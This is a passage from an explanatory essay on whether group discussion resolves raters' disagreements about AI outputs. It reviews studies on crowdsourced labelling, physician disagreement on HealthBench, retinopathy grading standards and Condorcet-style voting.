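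Discussion seems to have changed more minds than reading alone. Eleven of the 31 group members changed their vote, compared with two of the 12 interviewees. The interviewees read the same explanations, so their two changes show that reading alone can have an effect. The numbers are too small to measure the difference reliably, especially since six of the eleven changes happened in two groups.

Those two groups changed their minds in different ways. In one, a social counsellor had supported the algorithm until reading how it weighted people's characteristics. The counsellor objected that it favoured men and counted caring duties only against women. Another member called these "strong arguments", and three of the four members switched from yes to no. A program could have found the unequal weights, but people had to decide whether those weights were a reason to reject the system.

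In the other group, made up of retired people, three of the four members switched from no to yes. One said yes for the sake of an overall solution but denied any change of mind. Another agreed but was "leaning towards 'no'". Both then also voted yes in the private ballot. A secret vote after a discussion may therefore fail to reveal that people gave way to the group, and only the transcript shows why these two did.

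A third group argued about whether facts such as years of schooling can represent a person fairly. It reached no consensus and rejected the algorithm by majority vote, but one member called the exchanges the study's "centerpiece". Several interviewees said they missed hearing other perspectives. A researcher could supply some by passing on objections from earlier participants, but interviewees still couldn't question the people who raised them.

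Groups also took less time per person. Eight sessions of about 90 minutes included more than twice as many people as 12 one-hour interviews, in roughly the same total time. But the researchers didn't necessarily hear twice as much. The groups that worked together best were job counsellors and trainers who knew and trusted one another. In the two groups of job-seekers, people struggled with the explanations and gave up. One said, "I'm too stupid for that," and another thought everything had already been said.

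The algorithm would have scored job seekers, so their views mattered most. Interviews might have suited them better, but only one of the 12 interviewees was looking for work, which is too few to show whether they did.

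## Which disagreements can discussion settle?

Two people who disagree about an AI output may have noticed different things in it, known different facts or wanted different things from it. Discussion is better at resolving some of these disagreements than others. Schaekermann and colleagues had online workers explain their disagreements by choosing from six causes. Those causes also cover most of the reasons people can disagree about AI outputs.

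### Six causes of disagreement

*Overlooked details* are the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with. The teacher who missed the phone offer in the bereavement-leave message noticed it after one remark.

*Missing expertise* means that the rater lacks the knowledge to see something in the output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why people prefer different chatbot replies. In one example, a user asks for a way to find a "generator", a number whose powers produce every member of a certain set. One reply gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A mathematician could quickly explain the mistake, but a group without one could discuss the replies at length and still pick the wrong one.

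*Missing context* means the rater lacks a fact about the situation. Another user in Zhang and colleagues' data told a chatbot to "pretend you are a postgresql server", a kind of database. One reply described the server's strengths, while the other showed a command prompt for the user to type into. Only the user knows which they wanted, so raters who discuss it can only guess.

A *fuzzy definition* leaves the boundary between two labels unclear. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators sorting replies from Meta's Llama 2 split between "partial answer" and "failure to answer" in 93 cases. They had labelled some of the data before anyone wrote the guidelines. Discussion can produce the missing rule, but the next group will have the same argument unless somebody writes it down.

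*Contradictory evidence* means that the output has features that support both labels. Suppose a chatbot refuses to recommend a dose of a medicine but mentions the usual dose while explaining why. Raters deciding whether it refused can find a sentence to support either answer. Discussion can ensure that everyone has seen both sentences, but the group may need a third label.

*Subjectivity* means the answer depends on personal taste. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. Two raters can explain why they like long or short replies, but neither has much reason to change their mind.

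Zhang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs of replies in one dataset and 24% in another. In a sample of these splits from each dataset, length played a part in 38% and 44%, and errors in the replies in only 14% and 24%. A split could have several causes, and the researchers assigned the causes themselves, agreeing with a kappa of about 0.6. If they are right, the most common cause of disagreement about chatbot replies is length, which discussion is badly suited to settle. However, these raters were choosing the reply they preferred, and taste would matter less if they had to say whether a reply contained a false statement.

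### An experiment with an "irresolvable" option

Schaekermann and colleagues tested discussion on two tasks, with 40 short texts in each. In the sarcasm task, workers decided whether an Amazon review, such as one titled "Love at First Sip? Not", was sarcastic. The researchers chose reviews that had split an earlier set of five raters three to two. In the relation task, workers decided whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. For example, they had to decide whether a sentence saying that Litvinenko died in his home in London expressed that he "lived in" London. This task had official guidelines, and 25 of the sentences had known answers.

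Workers completed four timed stages. In the first, they labelled ten texts alone, highlighted evidence and predicted how far others would agree. The system then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two about a text. The second and third stages were two rounds of group chat. When members gave their private final answers, they also selected the causes of the disagreement. In the last stage, they wrote about why the group had or had not agreed. Because some workers dropped out, 102 of the 308 groups analysed were pairs who disagreed.

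A disagreement counted as resolved only if every member ended with the same one of the two original labels. The paper doesn't give a resolution rate for either task, but one of its statistical tests allows a rough estimate for the two tasks together. About half of 136 three-person groups settled on the label that two members had started with, so at least that many resolved their disagreement, and more did if any adopted the lone dissenter's label. The bonus for agreeing on the expert's answer may have raised the resolution rate.

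Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, reanalysed the published data and counted how often individual workers changed their labels:

| Change after discussion | Sarcasm task | Relation task |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the opposite label | 11.44% | 7.63% |
| Switched to "irresolvable" | 3.02% | 3.22% |

These figures include some texts that workers never discussed because they disagreed too little, so the figures are not resolution rates and probably understate how often discussion changed a disputed label.

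Schaekermann and colleagues could measure accuracy only in the relation task. They compared the discussion groups with 24 workers who reconsidered their labels and 26 who also saw how others voted. Workers who discussed the texts had significantly higher F1 scores than either comparison group, and higher scores than workers had before any reconsideration. Neither comparison group improved detectably. This suggests that the discussion itself helped, not just reconsidering the labels, although the comparison groups were small. The analysis also left out every label a worker changed to "irresolvable".

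Khadar and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they counted correct labels on 21 of the sentences, with accuracy rising from 47.16% to 48.86%. Both results can be true, because Khadar and colleagues pooled all the labels, including some on undisputed texts, while the original analysis scored each worker separately.

Accuracy was below 50% because workers often marked a relation as present when, under the guidelines, the sentence did not express it. These false positives made up 50.45% of all labels before discussion and 49.55% after. The system started a discussion only when workers disagreed, so it could not correct mistakes they all made.

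### What predicted agreement?

Schaekermann and colleagues used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the odds of an outcome, to find out which groups reached agreement. The table shows their results as probabilities for a group that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of agreeing.

| Change in the group | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| All members, rather than none, called the case subjective | 10% |
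| All members, rather than none, blamed contradictory evidence | 19% |
| All members, rather than none, blamed a fuzzy definition | 19% |
| Members wrote equal amounts, rather than one writing nearly everything | 18% |
| The group had three members, rather than two | 34% |

The other three causes did not improve the model's predictions enough to be kept. The task had no significant effect, and workers were, if anything, slightly more likely to resolve disagreements about sarcasm than those about relations. A task's subjectivity is therefore a poor guide to whether people can settle a particular case. In one sarcasm case, a worker said they had realized on rereading that the whole review was a joke.

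The workers selected these causes after the discussion, which weakens the result, because a group that has just failed to agree has an obvious reason to call the case subjective. When the researchers asked about causes before the discussion, the answers were quite different. In the relation task, 49% of workers blamed missing context before discussion and 24% did after it. Some of this change may come from who answered, because the earlier question went only to workers who expected disagreement.

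Equal contributions could also be a result of lasting disagreement rather than its cause, since two people who can't agree will keep typing. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from this finding that facilitators should let one person dominate.

Groups can also agree on a wrong answer. Among the resolved cases with known answers, groups were more likely to be right if members blamed missing context, and less likely if they thought the case needed expertise. Workers on the relation task were instructed not to guess at missing information. A member who noticed a gap could probably win the argument by citing that instruction, but a group that lacked expertise had no similar instruction to cite.

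The workers were not very good at predicting which cases would cause disagreement, so asking raters to do this may not save organisers much time. In the relation task, their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to agreement and disagreement, was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the sarcasm task, they did no better than chance.

None of the texts came from an AI system, and both tasks offered only two labels. Later work extended the approach to other settings. Cicero pairs online workers who are working on the same task, and Schaekermann, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, studied disagreements among 36 sleep-health professionals. Applying the results to chatbot replies is still an inference.

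### How Judgment Sieve sorts disagreements

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, present a way to decide which items need discussion before anyone spends time on it. They distinguish between ambiguity, where individual raters are unsure of their own judgement, and disagreement, where raters may each be sure but give different judgements. The process has five steps:

1. Several raters judge each item separately. Each marks the range of scores they would accept, instead of a single score.
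2. Software calculates an ambiguity score and a disagreement score for each item.
3. If ambiguity is above a threshold, somebody gathers more context and adds it to the item.
4. If disagreement is above a threshold, a new group rates the item, discusses it and writes a guideline to prevent similar disputes.
5. The organisers add the guideline to the instructions, and can repeat the process until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

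Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, and rater *i* accepts every score from lᵢ to uᵢ. With n raters, the ambiguity score is the average width of their ranges:

Ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap. But wide ranges would often overlap by chance, so the formula subtracts the overlap to expect if the other rater's range were in a random place. That expected overlap is simply the width of the other range:

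Disagreement = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [overlap(i, j) − (uⱼ − lⱼ)]

Here, overlap(i, j) is the share of rater i's range that lies inside rater j's. The minus sign at the front makes a higher score mean more disagreement. These are the scores for three invented pairs of ranges:

| Ranges the two raters accept | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9, and 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
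| 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.27 |

The first pair could be the payroll clerk and the hospice volunteer. Each is fairly sure about the leave message, but their ranges don't overlap. Subtracting the expected overlap of 0.2 from 0 gives each rater an agreement of −0.2, so the disagreement score is 0.2. In the second row, both raters are unsure in the same way. Their ranges overlap completely, so each has an agreement of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the disagreement score is −0.4. If the raters gave only the midpoints of their ranges, the average would be close to 0.5 in both rows, which would hide this difference.

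The disagreement formula ignores the distance between raters' ranges, which is a serious weakness. If one rater accepts only 0 to 0.02 and another accepts only 0.98 to 1, their disagreement score is just 0.02, even though they hold nearly opposite views. Two raters with equally narrow but adjacent ranges get the same score. The measure could therefore miss disputes between very confident people, which are often the ones most worth discussing.

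### Why ambiguous items get context first

When an item is above both thresholds, Chen and Zhang provide context before discussion. They reason that people who lack a necessary fact can only exchange guesses, and that more facts won't help people who already understand the item but apply different standards. For the database request, asking the user what they wanted would be quicker than a debate. For the phone offer, both raters already know what the message contains.

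Chen and Zhang cite Schaekermann and colleagues as evidence that discussion can fail when context is missing, but that evidence is weaker than it sounds. Although some workers said that missing context had made cases confusing, missing context did not predict whether groups would agree, and when they did agree, it predicted more correct answers. Chen and Zhang also accept that discussion should sometimes come first, because it can show which facts people need.

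The experiment tested the method on 50 pairs of words, which raters scored for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, which they scored for toxicity. For context, raters saw a sentence using each word or the comment that came before each Wikipedia comment. For discussion, 40 other people debated the items in groups of two or three and wrote guidelines, such as a rule that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. New raters then scored the items with these guidelines in their instructions. The experiment therefore tested whether guidelines from a discussion help people who didn't take part in it, but not whether the people in the discussion came to agree.

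For the most ambiguous 10% of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% in the word task and 25.7% in the toxicity task. For the 10% with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2% respectively. These results come from only five items per group, and items with extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them, even without any remedy. The mismatched remedy did not produce a significant reduction, which is some evidence that matching the remedy to the problem matters, but the differences between the two remedies weren't significant either.

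Applying the same remedy to every item worked less well. Context reduced average ambiguity in both tasks, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% and 3.54%, which could be due to chance. The guidelines had no significant effect on average ambiguity or disagreement. In a simulation that gave each uncertain item the matching remedy and left the rest alone, overall ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly. The study supports using discussion only for disputed items, but doesn't establish that the complete method is better than doing nothing.

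More uncertainty can also be an improvement. Raters became less sure how similar "bank" and "money" are after reading a sentence about a river bank. They had not considered that meaning, so their earlier confidence was partly mistaken.

### What a split vote hides

Doctors' votes on medical chatbot replies show how little a vote reveals about the cause of a disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements from a benchmark in which doctors decide whether a reply meets a criterion. In 22.5% of cases, the doctors disagreed. A separate group of doctors had already sorted some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

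| Type of uncertainty | Cases in which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| None | 13.2% |

Doctors apparently found it no harder to agree when medicine had no clear answer, possibly because they could agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed about twice as often when information was missing from the conversation, which supports Chen and Zhang's idea of adding context.

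These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they are more useful than one would expect from that figure. If missing information caused the whole gap, supplying it would lower the disagreement rate in this part of the data from about 19% to 13%, preventing nearly a third of the disagreements without any discussion.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict the rest from the wording of the criteria, the length of the replies, the medical specialty and the meaning of the text. Their best model using features of the text scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A few unusually strict or lenient doctors were not responsible either, since differences between individual doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements.

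The doctors recorded only "met" or "not met", without giving reasons. In 94.1% of cases there were just two doctors, so any disagreement was a tie. One of them might have missed a sentence, read the criterion more strictly or known about a side effect. An evaluator would need to correct the label in the first case, rewrite the criterion in the second and consult a specialist in the third. If each doctor wrote a one-sentence justification, the evaluator could often tell which case applied, and this would take much less time than a meeting.

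Some disagreements may have no cause that a justification could reveal. A doctor might answer the same question differently on another day, and we can't tell from the data how often this happens because no doctor judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading of a type of borderline biopsy only 53% of the time. If the doctors' HealthBench judgements were similarly unstable, the doctors might still give a sensible reason each time.

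### Are stated reasons the real reasons?

The main objection to relying on justifications is that people may make a judgement for one reason, or for no clear reason, and then think of a respectable explanation. The hospice volunteer might have disliked the leave message because it sounded cold, and noticed the phone offer only when the facilitator asked her to explain.

Some evidence suggests that people know more about their reasons than this objection implies. In the studies that *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports, people chose between options with several attributes and then stated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between the stated and estimated weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also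 correctly identified the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as chance would produce.

These results contradict earlier claims that people mostly don't know such things about themselves, but they mean that at least half of the participants got some part of their method wrong. The tasks were also simpler than judging a chatbot's reply, because people comparing options by their attributes know what there is to weigh, while a rater has to find the important features in a text. People in a workshop also have an audience, which gives them a motive to choose the reason that sounds best. The shift in the causes that Schaekermann and colleagues' workers reported is another sign that a stated reason may not be a direct record of what happened in someone's mind.

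But a justification can be useful even if it came after the judgement. Whatever first made the volunteer give a 2, the message contains a phone offer that the man didn't ask for. Other people can check those facts and decide whether they matter. The same is true when a rater points out a false statement or an unclear criterion. The objection is more damaging when an evaluator wants to know why people give the ratings they do, for example to predict how they would rate a different reply or to choose the weights in a rubric.

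Evaluators can test a stated reason by changing the output. They could delete the phone offer, wait long enough for the volunteer to forget her first score, and then mix the new version in with other messages for her to rate. If she still gives it a 2, the offer was probably not her main reason. Several pairs of messages would be better than one, since her score might change by chance.

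## Does discussion make judgements more accurate?

The leave message has no correct score, so nobody can say whether a group that settles on a 3 has become more accurate. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, such as whether the message contains an offer that the man didn't request. For such questions, a vote is a quicker alternative to discussion.

### How much does a vote gain?

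Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question separately, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. Any one of the three could be the one who is wrong, and each of these cases has probability p²(1 − p). So

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three raters has a 70% chance of noticing the phone offer, a majority will notice it 78.4% of the time. With five raters the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) uses this result, Condorcet's jury theorem, as the starting point for an experiment on discussion. By the same theorem, if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

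The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. In practice, a misleading question can fool most people in the same way. Suppose raters have a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. The average rater is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of three is right on 99.3% of the easy questions and 42.5% of the misleading ones. That is 70.9% overall, so voting adds less than one percentage point. A huge crowd would get every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, scoring 50%, which is worse than one person.

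Discussion could do better because a person who notices the phone offer can point to it. If that always convinced the others, a group of three would fail only when all three had missed the offer, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But a lone member who is right doesn't always persuade the others. According to earlier research cited in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), that member must understand the answer, be able and willing to demonstrate it, and have listeners who know enough to accept it. The phone offer is an easy case because anyone can reread the sentence.

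### One round of argument

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a written argument could correct errors that online workers had in common. The workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place, a task similar to the relation task Schaekermann and colleagues later used. The rules are less obvious than they look. For example, holding national office counts as living in the country, but working somewhere doesn't count as living there. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard.

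MicroTalk has three steps:

1. **Assess.** A worker answers the question alone.
2. **Justify.** The worker writes a reason for the answer.
3. **Reconsider.** The worker reads somebody else's argument for the opposite answer, then keeps or changes their own.

Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time, and workers who also justified their answers and read an opposing argument were right 71% of the time. Workers who had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time before reading an opposing argument, which accounts for more than half of the gain. Having to write a reason seems to help by itself, although the researchers could not rule out that weaker workers had dropped out.

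The full MicroTalk system saves money by showing arguments only to workers who disagree with an earlier answer. It then combines the final answers with a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable. On the same budget, MicroTalk got 84% of the sentences right, compared with 64% for the same statistical method without arguments and 58% for a plain majority vote.

Buying more votes did not improve accuracy. The largest budget paid for 24 votes per sentence, and individual workers were right about 58% of the time. If the sentences had been equally hard and the workers' errors independent, a majority vote among 24 workers would have been right about 78% of the time. The actual majority vote was no more accurate than a single worker, so the workers must have made many of the same errors.

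Arguments can also mislead people. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers gave up right answers because of bad arguments as gave up wrong answers because of good ones. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only workers whose written reasons were rated as complex by a readability formula. Those workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% when they reconsidered. The figure of 84% depends on this filter, which the researchers did not apply to the voters. This is probably not a serious flaw, because the filter made almost no difference to workers' first answers.

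Workers changed their answers 46% of the time when the researchers wrote the arguments, compared with 20% when other workers wrote them, but the changes were no more likely to correct a mistake. Another weakness is that in all 20 sentences the person had lived in the place, so anything that made workers more likely to answer "yes" would have raised their scores.

### Letting the workers argue back

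A MicroTalk worker can read an objection but can't reply to it. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single argument with a live chat. Workers first had to pass a quiz on the rules and practise recognising a good justification. They answered every question alone, and the system then paired workers who had given different answers. The two could argue until either chose to end the chat, and each could keep or change their answer. Anyone who still disagreed with another worker could join a new pair.

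On 23 sentences of the same kind, the 38 workers who chatted improved by 16.7 percentage points, while another 12 workers who used MicroTalk's one-round method improved by 6.8 points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the average worker spent about 29 minutes in discussions, compared with about four minutes reconsidering answers in the one-round group, so some of the larger gain could have come from thinking about the sentences for longer. The transcripts suggest that the arguments also mattered. When workers changed their answers, the researchers judged that an argument had convinced them in 79% of cases.

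The second task was a word puzzle based on the game Codenames. In a training example, workers had to choose which of "business", "card" and "knot" was related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". All three are related to "suit" or "tie", but a business is related to a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card". Twelve workers tried seven harder puzzles, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, or 83 of 84 answers.

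These puzzles are close to ideal for discussion because the researchers had checked that each had one best answer, and a worker who chose "knot" has little reason to keep that answer once a partner mentions speed. A dispute over whether a chatbot's summary is accurate might be as easy to settle if the source is short, but many factual disputes are harder.

Workers who had taken part in a discussion were right 73.9% of the time when they later judged new sentences alone, compared with 66.7% for workers who had not. That difference could easily be due to chance, so evaluators can't rely on one discussion to improve later solo ratings.

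### Groups that look for machine-written text

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, tested whether discussion helps people identify AI-written text. They gave 49 freelancers 14 three-paragraph news articles and asked them to find the one paragraph in each that a language model had written. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The freelancers first worked alone, then discussed the same articles in groups of two or three and submitted individual answers again.

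Half of the 20 groups also had DeepFakeDeLiBot, a chatbot that keeps a discussion going by asking questions, such as why somebody ruled out a paragraph, but never suggests an answer.

| Groups | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bot | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| With the bot | 48.9% | 57.4% |

Both kinds of group improved by about nine points. But nobody reread the articles alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from a second reading. The paragraphs came from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are now old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well people would recognise text from current models.

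The bot made no significant difference to accuracy, and four of the ten groups that used it did not improve. It did seem to make agreement more common, as members gave identical answers on 95% of articles with the bot and 85% without it. Judging the bot by how often groups reached consensus would therefore have overestimated its value.

### Four small groups against a large crowd

Holding several separate discussions can keep answers partly independent. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tried this with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is in metres, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, people answered all eight again on their own.

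The researchers had complete data from 1,400 people in 280 groups. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 original answers. A second chance to answer can't explain this, because answers to questions that nobody discussed improved by less than 3%. The result also held in a laboratory, where the average of four student groups was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people at the event.

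The agreed answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' original guesses. That fits Dalkey's experiments, in which one discussing group did no better than a group that filled in questionnaires. Discussion helped when there were three or more groups because it brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart. Different groups made different errors, and averaging cancelled some of them.

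An evaluator with 20 raters might therefore do better with four groups of five than with one large meeting. But the experiment used numerical estimates, which can be wildly wrong. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2015) reports that discussion helped on questions with a wide range of possible answers because it prevented egregious errors, but could make people less accurate than simple averaging on other tasks. A yes-or-no label can't be wildly wrong, so evaluators can't assume they would see the same gain.

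### The cases that eye specialists outvoted

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-step scale. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately. The specialists then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until all three accepted one grade. The final grades put 210 photographs at "moderate" or worse. This is how many of those cases the specialists had found before discussion:

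| Grader | Share of the 210 cases found |
|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% |

The majority missed the other 25 cases (11.9%), which the specialists added after adjudication. In 22 of these, the majority had seen no disease. Adjudication also removed ten photographs that the majority had wrongly placed in the moderate-or-worse group.

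The specialists found 77.0% of cases on average. The formula predicts that a majority of three such graders would find 86.6%, or 86.7% if each specialist's own rate is used. The actual majority found about three more cases than the second figure predicts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The specialists' errors therefore seem to have been nearly independent, unlike those of the MicroTalk workers.

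But the study can't establish this, because the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed. If all three had overlooked the same disease and called an eye healthy, the photograph would not be among the 210. Including such shared errors would have made the majority less accurate than the formula predicts.

Some of the 25 cases might also have been found without discussion. The specialists' initial grades must have differed in each case, because photographs were reviewed only when the grades differed. Flagging every photograph that at least one specialist had graded moderate or worse could have caught many of these cases. This would have produced some false alarms, but each specialist wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the remaining photographs.

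### When the group's verdict is the answer key

A more basic problem is that the study used the discussed verdict as the standard of truth, which makes discussion right by definition. The 74.6% for Specialist A is the share of cases in which A's first grade matched a verdict that A later helped to reach. If one specialist had talked the other two into seeing a disease that wasn't there, the study would have counted it as a case the vote had missed. The results show that discussion changed the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were more accurate. To show that, researchers would need a standard that didn't come from the discussion, such as a more detailed scan of the same eye.

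Some indirect evidence suggests that many of the changes were real corrections. Three other eye doctors graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' final grade on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed these and found that the most common reason was that the doctors had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36% of cases). In another 20%, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was a sign of disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Both kinds of disagreement can be checked by looking at the photograph again. But the specialists also used their discussions to define the boundaries between grades more precisely. In borderline cases, they were deciding what "moderate" would mean, so there was no earlier right answer.

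The choice of standard also changed how good an AI system appeared to be. Krause and colleagues tested three versions of a system that grades the photographs. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random diseased eye than to a random healthy one. Here, "diseased" means moderate or worse:

| Version of the system | Scored against the majority vote | Scored against the discussed verdict |
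|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Both columns show the same systems tested on the same photographs. The original system scores higher against the majority's grades than against the discussed ones, so the total improvement is 0.034 instead of 0.044. The difference in measured improvement was larger when the system had to detect disease of any severity. Sharper images then raised the score by only about 0.01 against the majority's grades, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the discussed ones. A team that relied on the vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

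The team chose the final system's settings using 3,737 other photographs that specialists had graded by the same procedure, so its high score partly shows that the system had learned to match this kind of verdict.

In a later test, the AI system helped to set the standard it was judged against. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. If the system and a local grader agreed on a photograph, their shared grade was usually treated as correct. Specialists adjudicated mainly the disagreements, plus a sample of about 5% of the agreed grades. The system found 97% of moderate or worse cases and the local graders found 74%. Both figures are probably too high, because a case that both missed would usually not be counted as a miss. The gap between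 them is more trustworthy, because counting those cases would lower both figures.

Language-model benchmarks can have the same problem if raters discuss only the replies they disagree about.

### When does discussion lower accuracy?

Burdea and Woon tested whether groups lose accuracy when their members stop judging independently. They had 250 students decide in groups of five whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Some groups voted without talking, while others could chat by text for up to three minutes first. The researchers sorted the statements by how many students had leaned towards the right answer beforehand.

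| Statements | Single votes, no chat | Group verdict, no chat | Single votes after chat | Group verdict after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |
| All | 52% | 53% | 60% | 60% |

On easy statements, chatting made individual students more accurate but groups less accurate. Students in the silent groups were each right 77% of the time. By the jury theorem, a majority of five such students should be right 92% of the time if they vote independently, and the silent groups matched this. Students who chatted were each right 81% of the time, which should give a correct majority 95% of the time, but their groups reached only 83%. Their members had mostly come to agree, so a majority of five was hardly more accurate than one vote.

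On hard statements, the same loss of independence helped. Most students were wrong about these, and a silent vote lowered accuracy from 33% to 22%. Chat eliminated this drop and also made individual votes more accurate, partly because students shared relevant facts.

Koriat's results on hard questions were less encouraging. In each of two experiments, 40 pairs of students answered questions alone, rated their confidence and then agreed on a joint answer. In one experiment the students compared the lengths of two irregular lines, and in the other they answered geography questions. Koriat deliberately included questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Lima is west of Miami (it is east).

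Discussion made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either experiment. It improved accuracy on questions that most people got right and reduced it on those that most people got wrong, but confidence rose on both. When pairs of participants chose the wrong answer about two misleading lines, their average confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% after it.

In the line experiment, pairs who already agreed never changed their minds, so the entire loss on misleading lines came from pairs in which one student had been right and gave way. The more confident student won 58% of disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography. Confidence is a useful guide on ordinary questions, but on misleading ones the students who were wrong tended to be at least as confident as those who were right. The student who was right also had no ruler to prove it. Some students argued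 by counting the segments in each line, which doesn't establish its length.

The two studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Koriat compared a pair's answer with the average individual's, whereas Burdea and Woon compared groups that talked with groups that only voted, and a vote is very easy to beat on hard questions. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because individual votes on hard statements also improved in Burdea and Woon's study, while joint answers got worse in Koriat's. This is probably because a group of five has a better chance than a pair of including somebody who knows a relevant fact, and because a fact about politics is easier to pass on than an impression of a line's length.

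A misleading question doesn't look misleading to the people answering it, and an evaluator can't identify one from their rise in confidence during discussion. As a precaution, the evaluator can include some items with known answers, record everyone's private answers before the discussion, and check whether the discussion moves people towards or away from the right answers.

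## How far can a group's verdict be trusted when no answer is correct?

When a question has no correct answer, such as whether a street feels welcoming, researchers can still check how a group's members came to agree and whether another group would reach the same verdict. Street Review, a project in Montréal, is a useful case because residents scored photographs of streets individually, discussed them, and then scored them as groups. The photographs show real streets, so applying the results to AI outputs is an inference, although a related project tested AI-generated images.

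### How Street Review worked

For *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) interviewed 28 residents and drew four criteria from what they said: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality (whether a street works for everyday tasks) and inclusivity (whether different people feel they belong there). Twelve people then joined three focus groups, in sessions of about three hours. They scored the images alone from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on each criterion, explained their scores to one another, and then agreed on a shared score for each image.

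The project's write-ups give different numbers of images. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) say that participants rated 20. Mushkani and Koseki say 120, because they photographed 20 streets from three positions each, with two pictures per position. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), gives both figures, 20 for the study of discussion and 120 for training an AI model.

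The published scores suggest that people rated more than one view of each street. Mushkani and colleagues divide the 12 participants into six demographic pairs, and two of the pairs gave Vivian Avenue 1.7 for inclusivity. Two whole-number scores can't average 1.7, but six can, which fits two people each rating three positions. If the groups did cover all 120 images in three hours, they had an average of 90 seconds per image for private scoring, discussion and the shared score, so most images can't have had much discussion.

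To train and test the AI model, the researchers used a rotating camera to take 250 frames at each of the 60 positions. They gave every frame the scores for its position, which made 15,000 labelled images. The trained model then scored about 45,000 unlabelled photographs from across the city. It explained 89% of the variation in scores on its test images, but those images came from only about nine positions. The result shows only that the model can reproduce the residents' scores, including any faults in them.

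### Three explanations for the rise in agreement

Mushkani measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, and the thesis charts the values before and after discussion. Agreement is higher among the group scores than among the individual scores on all four criteria, and it is higher for aesthetics than for inclusivity at both stages.

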